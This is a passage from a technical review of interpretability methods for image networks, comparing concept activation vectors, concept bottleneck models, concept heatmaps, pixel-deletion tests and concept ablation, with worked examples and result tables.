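| Classifier, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Pattern, pooled | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 | 0.913 |
| Segmentation, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |
| Mixed, pooled | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.205 | 0.968 |

The classifier CAV's accuracy falls from 33 points above chance to 5 on new backgrounds. Taken at face value, this drop means that nearly all of its above-chance accuracy depended on the background.

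That reading is too strong, partly because the pasted images are unusual. They have hard edges, mismatched light and objects at odd sizes, and a network trained on ordinary photographs may respond oddly to them. Pasting each car into the street from another photograph of a car would control for this, because it keeps the seams but restores the context. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report no such control. The segmentation CAV is a partial substitute, since it is tested on the same pasted images and its accuracy falls by only 4 points, but that accuracy was low to begin with.

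The probe's threshold also affects its accuracy on new backgrounds. The offset b comes from ordinary photographs, in which road adds to the score of most cars. Without the road, an image's score can drop below zero even if the car still raises it. In the two-channel example, the discriminant gives the concept the larger weight, but it correctly classifies 91 per cent of the concept images that include the context and only 64 per cent of those that don't. An accuracy near 0.5 on new backgrounds therefore doesn't mean that the vector ignores cars. Comparing scores on the same background with and without the pasted car would show how much the car contributes.

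The localisation scores are hard to judge without knowing how much of the image the concept masks cover on average. The classifier scores 0.161, meaning that 84 per cent of its positive attribution falls outside the concept, but a heatmap spread evenly over the image would score the share that the mask covers. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report only the minimum share, 1 per cent. If the objects cover 5 per cent of the image on average, 0.161 is about three times the chance level, and if they cover 16 per cent, it is no better than chance. The ranking of the methods is safer, because all of them are scored against the same masks. The segmentation CAV's lead is unsurprising, since its training objective rewards overlap with the masks. The pooled classifier's gain over the ordinary one, from 0.161 to 0.186, is more informative because neither was trained on masks.

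The robustness values, by contrast, understate the background's effect. All of them exceed 0.9, but a vector unrelated to any concept would also score above 0.9. In a layer with 100,352 activations, a random unit vector has an expected |v·Δ| / ‖Δ‖ of about 0.0025, which gives an R of 0.9975. The classifier CAV has an R of 0.938, so changing the background moves the activations about 25 times as far along it as along a random direction. For the segmentation CAV, the factor is about 4.

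The remedies help only a little, and even the best score on new backgrounds, 0.607, is just 11 points above guessing. Pooling improves the classifier CAV on all four measures. Training with masks gives the best results on new backgrounds but considerably lowers ordinary accuracy. The pooled mixed vector keeps the full 0.848 and does slightly better than the pooled classifier on the other three measures, so an analyst who has masks loses nothing by using it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also trained one vector on both objectives at once, but it was difficult to optimise and scored below the mixed vector on new backgrounds.

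Classifier and segmentation CAVs kept improving in accuracy as the number of training images per group rose from 10 to 250, while pattern CAVs started well and then stayed level. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues explain that a single photograph of a car off the road barely changes an average over 100 photographs, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit the exception. Images generated from classifier CAVs with larger training sets showed less of the surroundings for "car" and more eyes and snouts for "dog". A larger sample therefore lets a classifier learn more reliable signs of a car, even though roads recur in samples of every size. Pattern CAVs remain a sensible choice when only a few images are available.

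### Sky in the corners and 117 breeds of dog

Concept heatmaps revealed a suspected sky cue in vectors for "building" that none of these measures would have exposed. Other results suggest a general contrast between indoors and outdoors. The false positives for "building" often contained sky, and the vector for "sky" had a cosine similarity of −0.37 with the one for "toilet" and −0.36 with the one for "countertop". Checking for sky helps a probe considerably when it has to tell buildings from random photographs, many of them taken indoors. According to Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, the photographs that ranked highest for a vector were less useful than heatmaps for finding such cues, because they show a whole scene without indicating which part contributed to the ranking.

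The TCAV scores for "dog" were about 0.7 for dog breeds and near 0.5 for most other classes, which is the best evidence that the vectors also capture some of the concept. ResNet50 distinguishes 117 dog breeds, and the researchers assumed that a common "dog" direction should raise the outputs for these breeds more than for other classes. It did so with every method, and the scores differed between methods mainly by a small constant shift. Some related classes, such as primates, also had raised scores. With pooled vectors, the shift disappeared and the peak for primates shrank, so pooling seems to make the vector more specific to dogs.

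A vector for "gardens and leads" could produce a similar pattern if the network used gardens and leads to recognise dogs, so the scores show only that the outputs for dog breeds depend on something in the vector. The test also covers only "dog", a favourable concept because its false positives were animals rather than lawns. The "car" vector, with its roads and vegetation, has not been tested this way. Even for "dog", the result depends on the layer, and several late layers showed no clear rise for dog breeds, although probes tend to be more accurate in later layers. Choosing the layer with the most accurate probe may therefore mean choosing a worse vector.

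### Concept bottleneck models

The same problem arises in networks that have concepts built into their design. A concept bottleneck model first scores each concept in a named list, such as "curved beak", and then predicts the class from these scores. A user can inspect the scores behind a prediction and correct one that looks wrong. This is useful only if the "curved beak" score depends on the beak, but the training objective rewards the right answer whichever part of the image the model uses.

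The usual dataset for these tests is CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Its labels cover 312 attributes, of which most studies use 112, and the positions of 15 body parts, so researchers can check whether a score depends on the right part of the bird.

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) ran this check on eight networks in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*. For each concept in each photograph, they computed a heatmap with Grad-CAM++, which uses gradients to estimate which areas raised the score. They then drew a 90-by-90-pixel box around the heatmap's peak and counted how often it contained the annotated part. Standard bottleneck models scored between 11.7 and 26.2 per cent. The three vision transformers, which have no convolutional layers, scored below 14 per cent, and the five convolutional networks scored between 19 and 26. If the images were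 224 pixels wide, as is usual, the box covers 16 per cent of the area, so a randomly placed peak would score about that or less. A variant that takes its concept scores from CAVs scored higher on the convolutional networks, at 34 to 46 per cent.

Low scores could also mean that Grad-CAM++ highlights the wrong region. In one example from Huang and colleagues that does not depend on Grad-CAM++, removing a bird's head from a photograph lowered the predicted probability of "grey forehead" only from 86.4 to 82.7 per cent.

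Huang and colleagues blame average pooling, which mixes the features of all image regions before the model predicts any concept. Their alternative compares each position with learned templates for parts of the bird and keeps the best match. With further training terms that align the feature maps with the image, it scored between 42 and 71 per cent. The finding that pooling improves concept vectors comes from a different comparison. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues probe a network that is already trained, so pooling restricts only the probe. Huang and colleagues train the network itself through the pooling step, so training does not penalise a forehead score built from belly features.

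### Masking the part and masking something else

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested the dependence directly, without heatmaps. A model respects locality, in their terms, if each concept prediction depends only on the region that determines the concept. Let c_j(x) be the predicted probability of concept j, and M_k(x) the image after blacking out the region of concept k. They compared

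|c_j(M_j(x)) − c_j(x)| and |c_j(M_k(x)) − c_j(x)|,

where k is a concept whose region does not overlap with that of j. The first change should be large and the second small. On CUB, the averages were 0.113 and 0.107, so hiding the tail changed the prediction of tail colour hardly more than hiding some other part. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the concepts are whole objects such as bowls, they were 0.144 and 0.095. Filling the masked regions with average values instead of black gave similar results on CUB.

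Newer kinds of bottleneck model had smaller values on CUB, such as 0.035 and 0.034 for concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector as well as a score. A prediction that barely changes when the concept itself disappears from the image is not local, so these values do not support Raman and colleagues' view that the models may be an improvement.

In a second test, Raman and colleagues generated simple images with a triangle or a square at each of several locations, chosen independently so that no shape gave any information about another. They searched for the change outside a concept's region that most altered the model's prediction for that concept. In a seven-layer bottleneck model with perfect accuracy, such changes could move the prediction from 0 to 1. Seven-layer models still failed completely when their receptive field was the same size as in shallower models, so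 depth mattered more than the receptive field.

Yet the same kind of model did well under ordinary masking, with an average change of 0.500 for the relevant region and 0.052 for irrelevant ones. The search finds the worst possible change, which may not resemble anything in a real photograph, while masking is closer to what happens when a part is hidden from view. If masking is the better guide to ordinary behaviour, then the poor result on CUB comes largely from the data, in which a bird's chest colour often reveals its tail colour. Raman and colleagues' results on training data also support this explanation, since models trained on more combinations of concepts gave more consistent predictions across images with the same label for a concept, on the artificial images as well as on CUB and COCO.

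### Narrowing what each score can depend on

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the concept scores reveal about the species. If each of the 112 scores conveyed only whether its attribute is present, together they should identify the species about as well as the attributes do. The best of the classifiers trained on the attributes that annotators recorded for each photograph identified the species correctly in 37.5 per cent of the test images, compared with 0.5 per cent for guessing. A higher accuracy from a model's concept scores suggests that they contain information about the species from elsewhere in the image.

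Wide receptive fields can let such information into concept scores, because a "beak" score computed from the whole bird can vary with anything that distinguishes the species. Saralajew and colleagues therefore replaced ResNet50 with BagNets, convolutional networks in which the output at each position depends only on a small image patch of fixed size. Each concept's score was its highest value at any position. They trained the networks on concept labels only, then froze the scores and fitted a linear classifier to predict species from them.

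| Network | Area each position can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

The fall from 72 to 43 per cent reduced concept accuracy by only 5 points, so most of the lost species information was not needed to predict the concepts. The lower two rows are harder to interpret because a patch of 9 by 9 pixels is too small to show the shape of a beak or the pattern of a wing, and the scores lose information about the concepts too. Saralajew and colleagues also point out that swapping the network may change more than its receptive field, and they do not treat the figures as an exact causal breakdown.

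The researchers cropped each photograph around the bird, so the wider field mostly covers more of the bird rather than the background. The audit therefore measures leakage from the rest of the object that a concept belongs to, which a test with pasted backgrounds would miss.

The figures of 43 and 37.5 per cent may be close only by coincidence. The networks in the table trained on labels set by majority vote among the annotations for each species, so all photographs of a species have the same labels, while the reference figure comes from labels for individual photographs. With individual labels, BagNet-33's scores gave 25 per cent. A standard bottleneck model trained on the same individual labels is a fairer comparison with the reference, and it gave 57 per cent, which is well above it. Some of the difference could be legitimate, since a graded score can convey more about a wing than a yes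 or no. However, when the researchers rounded the scores to yes or no, the figure was still 52 per cent.

The species-wide labels are a source of leakage. They agree with the individual annotations for only about 82 per cent of photograph-concept pairs, partly because a bird's pose may hide its legs or tail and partly because labelling by species-wide vote erases differences between males and females. A model that followed the visible evidence would therefore match the species-wide labels about 82 per cent of the time. Standard bottleneck models match them 95 per cent of the time, which is possible only by using cues to the species. Training the concept scores and the species prediction together makes the leakage worse. For BagNet-33, joint training raised species accuracy from 43 to 55 per cent but lowered concept accuracy from 90 to 71 per cent.

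A concept score can come from the wrong part of the animal even when the model uses only small patches. Saralajew and colleagues used BagNet-33 to trace each score to the patch that produced it, and counted how often the patch's centre lay within about 34 pixels of the annotated part. When every photograph of a species had the same labels, the share was 80 per cent for head concepts, 18 per cent for body concepts and 1 per cent for tail concepts. The head is the most distinctive part of many species, so with these labels it predicts the tail's colour as well as the tail does. When each photograph had its own labels, the shares were 59, 46 and 8 per cent.

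In a last test, the researchers blurred the part that a concept refers to. BagNet-33's score for the concept, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell by 0.44, compared with about 0.08 when they blurred a random area. Much of this drop came from head concepts, whose scores fell by 0.76, while scores for concepts about other parts fell by only 0.14. In a concept embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the score fell by 0.034 when they blurred the relevant part and by 0.017 when they blurred a random area. Yet blurring the relevant part changed this model's species prediction in 19 per cent of cases, and a user who checked the concept scores to find out why would see almost no change.

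## Do concept heatmaps mark the concept, and what does deleting the marked pixels show?

The concept heatmaps described so far break a concept score down by position, and they look the same whichever class the network predicts. An engineer testing a car detector usually wants to know whether the detector used the wheels to find a particular car. Motzkus and colleagues developed global-to-local concept attribution (glCA) to answer this kind of question. It traces a detection back to the pixels and keeps only the part that lies along a concept vector.

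### From a detection back to the pixels

The tracing uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method that divides an output score among the neurons of the layer below, then among those of the next layer down, until it reaches the pixels. The share of the score that a neuron receives is its relevance. Neuron j passes its relevance R_j to each neuron i that feeds it, in proportion to what i contributed:

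R_(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j, and R_i = Σ_j R_(i←j),

where z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j and z_j is the sum of all contributions to j. Suppose a neuron with relevance 10 received a contribution of 4 from a channel for dark discs and 1 from a channel for grey surfaces. The channels then get relevances of 8 and 2. The total stays at 10, and in the ideal case every layer has the same total, a property called conservation.

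At the layer of the concept vector v, glCA interrupts this process. If R^h is the relevance that has arrived there through h, the upper part of the network, then the method computes

R_CAV = R^h · v

and propagates the result through g, the lower part, with the usual rules. A strict dot product would leave one number per position, while the remaining steps need one per channel, so the formula makes most sense if v weights the relevance channel by channel. This reading fits a remark by Motzkus and colleagues that an older method, which keeps the relevance of a single channel, is the special case where v is 1 for that channel and 0 for the rest.

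In the example, a pure "wheel" vector (1, 0) leaves relevances of 8 and 0. The earlier vector (0.6, 0.8), which includes road, leaves 4.8 and 1.6, so some road will appear in the heatmap. The totals are 8 and 6.4 instead of 10, so relevance is no longer conserved. Motzkus and colleagues accept this because they regard the projection as filtering out information unrelated to the concept, but it means the heatmap's values are not shares of the detection's score. A vector of length 1 spread evenly over 512 channels has weights of about 0.04, so the total shrinks to about 4 per cent even if all the relevance belongs to the concept. Totals are comparable between images for one vector, but not between vectors.

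A glCA heatmap depends on the network's output, unlike a heatmap of the concept score. In the earlier "minivan" network, whose output depends only on road, a pure "wheel" vector gives an empty glCA heatmap. For a detector that does use wheels, road can still appear in the "wheel" heatmap, either because the vector includes road or because a single number at the wheel's position combines wheel and tarmac, and LRP passes its relevance down to both.

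An object detector outputs many candidate boxes, each with a score for every class. The backward pass can start from all positive class scores in the image, from selected classes or from a single detection. It explains the class scores, not the box coordinates.

### Where the heatmaps fall

Motzkus and colleagues tested two detectors trained on COCO: SSD, which predicts all boxes in a single pass, and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. They used Broden images to fit classifier CAVs, pattern CAVs and Net2Vec vectors, each with one weight per channel. The localisation score is again the share of positive attribution, here relevance, that falls inside the concept's mask.

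For most concepts, Net2Vec localised best in its best layer, as expected, since it trains on masks. Pattern CAVs scored significantly lower than the other two methods in most layers of SSD, and their heatmaps tended to include the rest of the object and correlated background. The exception was "plant", which pattern CAVs localised best, although Motzkus and colleagues add that the other methods failed to find a good vector for it. In ResNet50, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found the lowest localisation scores for pattern CAVs and the highest for vectors trained on masks.

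The heatmaps of classifier CAVs and Net2Vec depended greatly on the layer, concentrating on the concept in some layers but not in others. Pattern CAVs gave similar, rather scattered heatmaps in every layer. This stability is not necessarily an advantage, because a concept's usual surroundings leave traces in every layer, so a vector that includes them can be just as stable.

Classifier CAV heatmaps were not more precisely located on the concept in the layers where the CAV separated images more accurately. For Net2Vec, the training score did rise with localisation, but this is not very informative because both measure overlap with a mask. The finding for classifier CAVs agrees with the evidence from probes trained without the concept, but it comes from comparing curves for four concepts ("ear", "eye", "plant" and "wheel"). Motzkus and colleagues had also excluded concepts that a classifier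 recognised with less than 85 per cent accuracy, which may have hidden a weak relationship.

### Which wheels count as "wheel"

The researchers next compared the relevance at the layer with and without the projection. The ratio of the two estimates how much of an image's processing lies along the concept vector. When they sorted images by this ratio for "wheel", neighbouring images had wheels of similar size and orientation and showed similar types of vehicle. Net2Vec favoured large wheels, which the researchers attribute to the coarse masks used in training. They say a medium-sized wheel on a bicycle seen from the side might fit the vector best, while the small wheels of an aeroplane or an office chair might not fit it at all.

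Motzkus and colleagues conclude that a concept vector represents typical examples of a concept rather than the whole concept. If they are right, context affects the vector in a way that a localisation score can miss. For example, a heatmap may mark exactly the wheel and still depend on the wheel being part of a bicycle.

However, the sorting does not prove this, because the ratio depends on both the detection and the vector. A detector can recognise an office chair by its seat and back, so the wheels would get little relevance even if the vector represented them perfectly. Sorting the same images by the plain concept score, v·g(x), would remove the influence of the detection and show whether the vector responds less to small wheels.

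### Surfboards in detections of people

COCO contains many photographs of people with sports equipment, and a detector might learn to use the equipment to find the people. Motzkus and colleagues fitted Net2Vec vectors for several objects and traced individual "person" detections through them. For "surfboard", "skis" and "stop sign", the heatmaps showed clear positive relevance on the object itself. Motzkus and colleagues interpret this as the detector using features that are unnecessary for recognising a person.

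The pictures support the claim that some relevance for "person" passes through features of surfboards, but not that the amount is large enough to matter. The projection suppresses everything except the surfboard direction, so the remaining relevance will tend to fall on the surfboard whether that relevance is 1 or 40 per cent of the original. Painting over the surfboard and running the detector again would show how much the "person" score depends on it. A useful negative control would be the same heatmap for an object that appears near people no more often than chance.

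### Deleting pixels step by step

Deletion tests address part of this problem by changing the image and observing the output. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of an image by their heatmap values.
2. Replace the highest-ranked few per cent with pixels from a reference image, which may be black, grey or a blurred copy.
3. Run the network on the altered image and record the class score.
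4. Replace more pixels, repeat until none of the original is left, and compute the area under the curve of scores.

In the deletion test, a good ranking makes the score fall early, so a small area is better. The insertion test starts from the reference image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is better. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) gives both areas as averages of the class score over the fractions of the image replaced, and cautions that they describe the output only along one sequence of altered images. The tests remain standard, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single figure. It uses two kinds of replacement because the choice can affect the result.

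Motzkus and colleagues deleted pixels in the order given by glCA heatmaps for "eye" and "wheel" and tracked the class score of one detected object. All three kinds of vector lowered the score faster than a random order. Pattern CAVs gave some of the largest drops, although they had been the worst at localising most concepts. Net2Vec gave a similar drop at first, but then the score stayed noticeably higher.

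The researchers suggest that pattern CAVs did well because they include more context, which shifts the heatmap from the concept towards anything relevant to the class. They offer two explanations for Net2Vec's results. It found no suitable vector in one layer, and in others it gave negative relevance to parts of the object outside the concept, so the test deleted empty background before those parts.

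### Why context improves the deletion score

In a small example that reproduces both effects, a photograph of a car is divided into 100 patches, and the "car" score is the sum of their contributions. Ten wheel patches add 0.2 each, twenty bodywork patches add 0.3 each, twenty road patches add 0.1 each, and the other fifty add nothing. The score is 10, of which the wheels contribute 2. The table compares five heatmaps that are all meant to show "wheel". It gives the deletion area as a fraction of the area for an unchanged score.

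| Heatmap labelled "wheel" | Localisation score | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Marks exactly the wheels; the rest follows in random order | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Marks exactly the wheels and rates bodywork negative | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| Marks only bodywork | 0 | 0.30 |
| Marks every patch by its contribution to "car" | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Random order | about 0.1 | 0.50 |

A heatmap that misses every wheel and marks bodywork scores better on deletion than a perfect "wheel" heatmap. The heatmap that ranks patches by their contribution to "car" does best, but it is an ordinary class heatmap and contains no information about the concept. A perfect "wheel" heatmap that also gives bodywork negative values does worse than a random order, because the patches that contribute most to "car" are deleted last. Insertion gives the same ranking here, since the insertion area for a simple sum is 1 minus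 the deletion area.

The deletion test is therefore valid for a heatmap meant to explain the class score. A concept heatmap is meant to explain only the part of the score that depends on the concept, so it scores worse on the test for leaving out the rest. If the network uses bodywork and road, a vector that excludes them better will produce a heatmap that does worse. The strong drop for pattern CAVs shows that their heatmaps cover pixels useful to the class. It is not evidence that these pixels show the concept, and together with the low localisation scores it suggests that many do not.

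Insertion has a related weakness. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), which studies networks that label every pixel, found that insertion tends to favour broader heatmaps and uses it only as a supplementary measure. A concept vector that includes context usually produces a broader heatmap.

### Tracking the concept instead of the class

In a second test, Motzkus and colleagues deleted pixels in the same order but recorded the localisation score and the share of the layer's relevance that lies in the direction of the concept vector. Both fell sharply during the first steps. They conclude that the heatmaps are faithful to the concept's encoding in the network and to its use in the detections.

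The share of relevance is a better measure than the class score, because deleting bodywork no longer improves the test result of a vector that doesn't respond to bodywork. But the same vector both selects the pixels and measures the effect of deleting them. With the contaminated "wheel" vector (0.6, 0.8), the heatmap marks wheels and road, the test deletes both, and the share along the vector falls as expected. This shows that the heatmap marks the pixels the vector responds to, whatever they depict. A simple control would delete pixels by the "wheel" heatmap and track the share along a separate "road" vector. If that share fell just as quickly, the deletion would be removing road.

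The fall in the localisation score is more informative, because the score depends on masks that people drew. If the highest-ranked pixels had been mostly road, deleting them would have left a larger share of the relevance on the wheels, and the score would have risen. The fall therefore suggests that the highest-ranked pixels were mainly on the concept, at least in the layer for which the researchers report it.

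### Images unlike any in the training data

Deletion tests also face an older objection: a network may fail on an image with missing pixels because it has never seen such an image, rather than because those pixels mattered. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet50 trained on unaltered photographs fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the information needed for the task was still there.

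Hooker and colleagues' remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deletes the highest-ranked pixels from all training and test images and trains new networks from scratch. If the new networks are much less accurate, the deleted pixels contained information that the remaining pixels could not replace. The researchers tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 inputs, only 4 of them informative, and ranked the informative inputs last, the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this ranking look good, but with retraining it did not fall until informative inputs were deleted.

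Retraining makes it harder to judge whether a heatmap is faithful, because the retrained network is not the one that the heatmap explains. If a car detector ignores road but road predicts cars, a retrained network can learn to use the road. ROAR then measures which pixels are informative in the dataset. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network changes but argue that if accuracy falls, the original network very likely used the deleted inputs.

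*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a network retrained on images with deleted pixels can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If the pixels marked by a "wheel" heatmap were deleted, two round gaps side by side would still reveal a car.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that the shape of the deleted areas can matter more than the information a heatmap contains about the network. They deleted half of each bird photograph in the CUB dataset, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. Retrained networks classified 71 per cent of the birds correctly after the scattered deletion and 28 per cent after the rectangular one, though neither deletion depended on the network. Blurring a heatmap also makes the deleted areas more compact. It improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons,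 although blurring cannot add information about the network.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied the problem without retraining. When they blacked out square patches of photographs, ResNet50 increasingly predicted classes such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze", which resemble the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed rapidly even when they removed the least relevant patches first. They also tested LIME, a method that rates image regions by switching them off. Deleting patches in the order LIME gave for the network changed its predictions at roughly the same rate as deleting them in random order, so the test did not distinguish a real explanation from a random one.

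Training convolutional networks with half the patches hidden reduced the problem. Vision transformers avoid most of it because they process an image as a set of patches and can leave some out.

More recent work tries to keep the original network or change it as little as possible. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the network so that altered images are less unusual for it. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) fills the gaps with an image generator, guided towards the network's second most likely class. It replaces at most half of the image, because beyond that the generator often adds a new object. A generator would need such guidance for concept heatmaps too, because without it the generator would probably fill an empty wheel arch with another wheel.

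Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the network unchanged and correct its outputs. In one of their examples, a classifier recognises a tumour in a brain scan but predicts "healthy" when irrelevant regions are blacked out, even though the tumour is still visible. They define the bias as the divergence between how often the network predicts each class on altered images and on intact ones. Their correction replaces the vector of class scores z with Wz + b, where W and b are chosen so that altered images get the same predictions as the intact originals. This reduced the bias about as well as retraining, and often better.

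The evidence on images comes from medical data and a vision transformer, so it may not carry over to detectors like SSD. With 1,000 classes, the matrix W has a million entries, and Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting in such cases. The correction also learns to restore the original prediction even for images that have lost the decisive evidence, so it could hide some of the effect that a deletion test is meant to measure.

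*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) shows that isolated missing pixels lower a network's score by making the image unusual, as well as by removing information. How much this affects the glCA results is uncertain. Pattern CAVs gave the more scattered heatmaps, so part of their strong drop could come from the scatter. But deleting pixels in random order scatters the gaps most and gave the weakest drop, so the heatmaps must contain real information about the class. This effect therefore casts more doubt on the differences between the vector types than on their shared advantage over random deletion.

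A perfect method of removing pixels would not solve the concept problem either. In the car example, deleting a patch removes exactly that patch's contribution, yet a heatmap of the bodywork still scores better than a heatmap of the wheels.

### Visual-TCAV and a test with known answers

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, separate the location of the concept from its effect on the class. They take the difference of mean activations, as in a pattern CAV, and average it over positions to get one weight p_k for each channel k. The concept map for an image is

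M(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k p_k · a_k(i, j)),

where a_k(i, j) is the activation of channel k at position (i, j). They rescale M to the range from 0 to 1 by comparing it with typical values for the example images, so an image without the concept should have a nearly empty map. The importance of the concept for a class is then

A = Σ_(i,j) M(i, j) · Σ_k p_k · IG_k(i, j),

with p_k also rescaled and negative weights set to zero. IG stands for integrated gradients, a method that divides the class score among the activations by adding up gradients on the way from all-zero activations to the actual ones. A therefore reflects the size of an effect, whereas a TCAV score counts only signs.

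To test the method, De Santis and colleagues put coloured letter tags on photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. They trained five networks on data in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the images had their class's tag, then tested them on images with the wrong tags. A network had to be relying on the object if it still classified these images correctly, and on the tag if it failed.

The attributions matched this behaviour well. As the share of tagged training images rose, attribution for "zebra" fell along with accuracy, and attribution for the cucumber tag rose. TCAV scores for the objects were nearly the same in the first four networks, although these networks relied on the objects to very different degrees. The most convincing result is that the method gave the zebra tag almost no importance in the fifth network. This was correct, because that network had not learned the zebra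 tag and classified any image without either of the other two tags as "zebra".

The experiment shows that the attributions are largely faithful to the network, but it is a weak test of concept alignment. The vectors for the randomly placed tags had no natural context, as with the captions in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The "taxi" vector had the street as context, since taxis appear on streets and cucumbers and zebras mostly don't. But a wrong tag leaves both the taxi and the street in the picture, so high accuracy shows only that the network used something other than the tag. An attribution that assigned the street's effect to "taxi" would have matched the known answer just as well.

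De Santis and colleagues argue that users can be sure from the concept map that the attribution belongs to the intended concept. A "car" map that covers the road does reveal a contaminated vector, but how precisely a map can show this depends on the layer. Earlier layers gave finer maps, but the networks did not recognise "car" well there. In deeper layers, each position depends on a larger part of the image, so the edge between wheel and road becomes less certain.

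### Strong signals in transformers

In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied which parts of a concept heatmap are reliable in transformers, which divide an image into patches and represent each patch by a vector called a token. They scored every token by its dot product with a concept vector. Even in the best layers, only about 40 per cent of the tokens on a concept scored higher than nearly all tokens from images without it. The rest were hard to distinguish from background.

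Goldberg and colleagues found that the tokens with extremely high scores, which they call SuperActivators, were much more reliable. When they predicted whether a COCO image contained a concept from its highest-scoring token, the F1 score was 0.83, compared with 0.67 when they used the average over all tokens. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure between 0 and 1. Detection was usually best with a threshold that only the top 5 to 10 per cent of on-concept tokens exceeded. Lower thresholds found more of the concept but also picked up too much else.

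Goldberg and colleagues also used these tokens to improve heatmaps. An ordinary heatmap marks the parts of the image that make its tokens similar to the concept vector. In a kitchen scene, the heatmap for "person" spread to jars and pans. They replaced the concept vector with the average of the image's own SuperActivators. On COCO, the new heatmaps matched the human masks at least as well as the ordinary ones with all nine attribution methods they tried.

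This target is specific to one image, so it can leave out the kitchen features that were averaged into the "person" vector from its training photographs. It can also include incidental details of the person, such as shirt colour, which would improve the overlap with the mask without representing "person" any better. The comparison covered only images that contained the concept and at least one SuperActivator.

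The new heatmaps also had better insertion and deletion scores, but these are harder to interpret. Goldberg and colleagues tracked similarity to the target rather than a class score, which avoids rewarding pixels that are merely useful to the class. But if each heatmap is compared with its own target, the scores measure different things, and an average of the image's own tokens should be easier to match than a vector fitted on other images.

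Their theoretical explanation depends on attention, which increases the gaps between tokens that already score highly. Convolutional networks like the one in SSD lack this mechanism, so the result does not show that their strongest activations are equally reliable. Net2Vec's cut-off is not equivalent, because it applies to single channels rather than to the concept score.

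## What does removing a concept inside the network show?

Deleting a pixel removes everything the image shows at that point, whether concept or context. Concept ablation leaves the image alone and works on the activations instead. The analyst runs the image through the lower layers, subtracts the component of the activations along the concept vector, and lets the upper layers compute an output from the rest. For activations a and a concept vector v of length 1, the altered activations are

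a′ = a − (a·v)v.

The edited activations a′ have no component along the unit vector v, since a′·v = a·v − (a·v)(v·v) = 0. If the edit changes the output, the output depended on something that lies along v.

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) derives this formula by finding the activation a′ that is closest to a and has a concept score of zero. If the score includes an offset b, as in a classifier CAV, the same derivation gives a′ = a − (a·v + b)v. This moves the activation onto the classifier's boundary, where the concept is as likely to be present as absent. The two formulas define absence differently, and the activation of a real photograph without the concept need not match either.

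Analysts can also add a little of the concept. Li and colleagues look for the step of length ε that raises the concept score most, which moves a to a + εv. For small ε, the change in output divided by ε is the concept sensitivity that TCAV uses. Addition and ablation can give different results. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as the wheel activation rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. For a photograph with a wheel activation of 2, a small addition doesn't change the output, but ablation lowers it from 1 to 0.

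### Removing a concept the network never used

In the earlier two-channel example, channel 1 encodes the concept and channel 2 the context, and the pattern CAV is (0.78, 0.62) because the two usually occur together. Without noise, an image that contains both has activations (1, 1). Ablating the CAV direction subtracts about (1.10, 0.88) and leaves (−0.10, 0.12). If the network's output equals channel 2, it falls from 1 to 0.12, a large effect even though the output doesn't depend on the concept. For an image with the concept but not the context, the output falls from 0 to −0.49.

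The table gives the fall in output for an image with activations (1, 1), using the vectors from the earlier example.

| Vector | Activations after ablation | Fall if the network uses only the concept | Fall if it uses only the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| True concept direction (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Pattern CAV (0.78, 0.62) | (−0.10, 0.12) | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| Discriminant (0.86, 0.51) | (−0.18, 0.31) | 1.18 | 0.69 |
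| Discriminant, both channels clean (1.00, 0.08) | (−0.07, 0.91) | 1.07 | 0.09 |
| Discriminant, only the context channel clean (0.12, 0.99) | (0.86, −0.11) | 0.14 | 1.11 |

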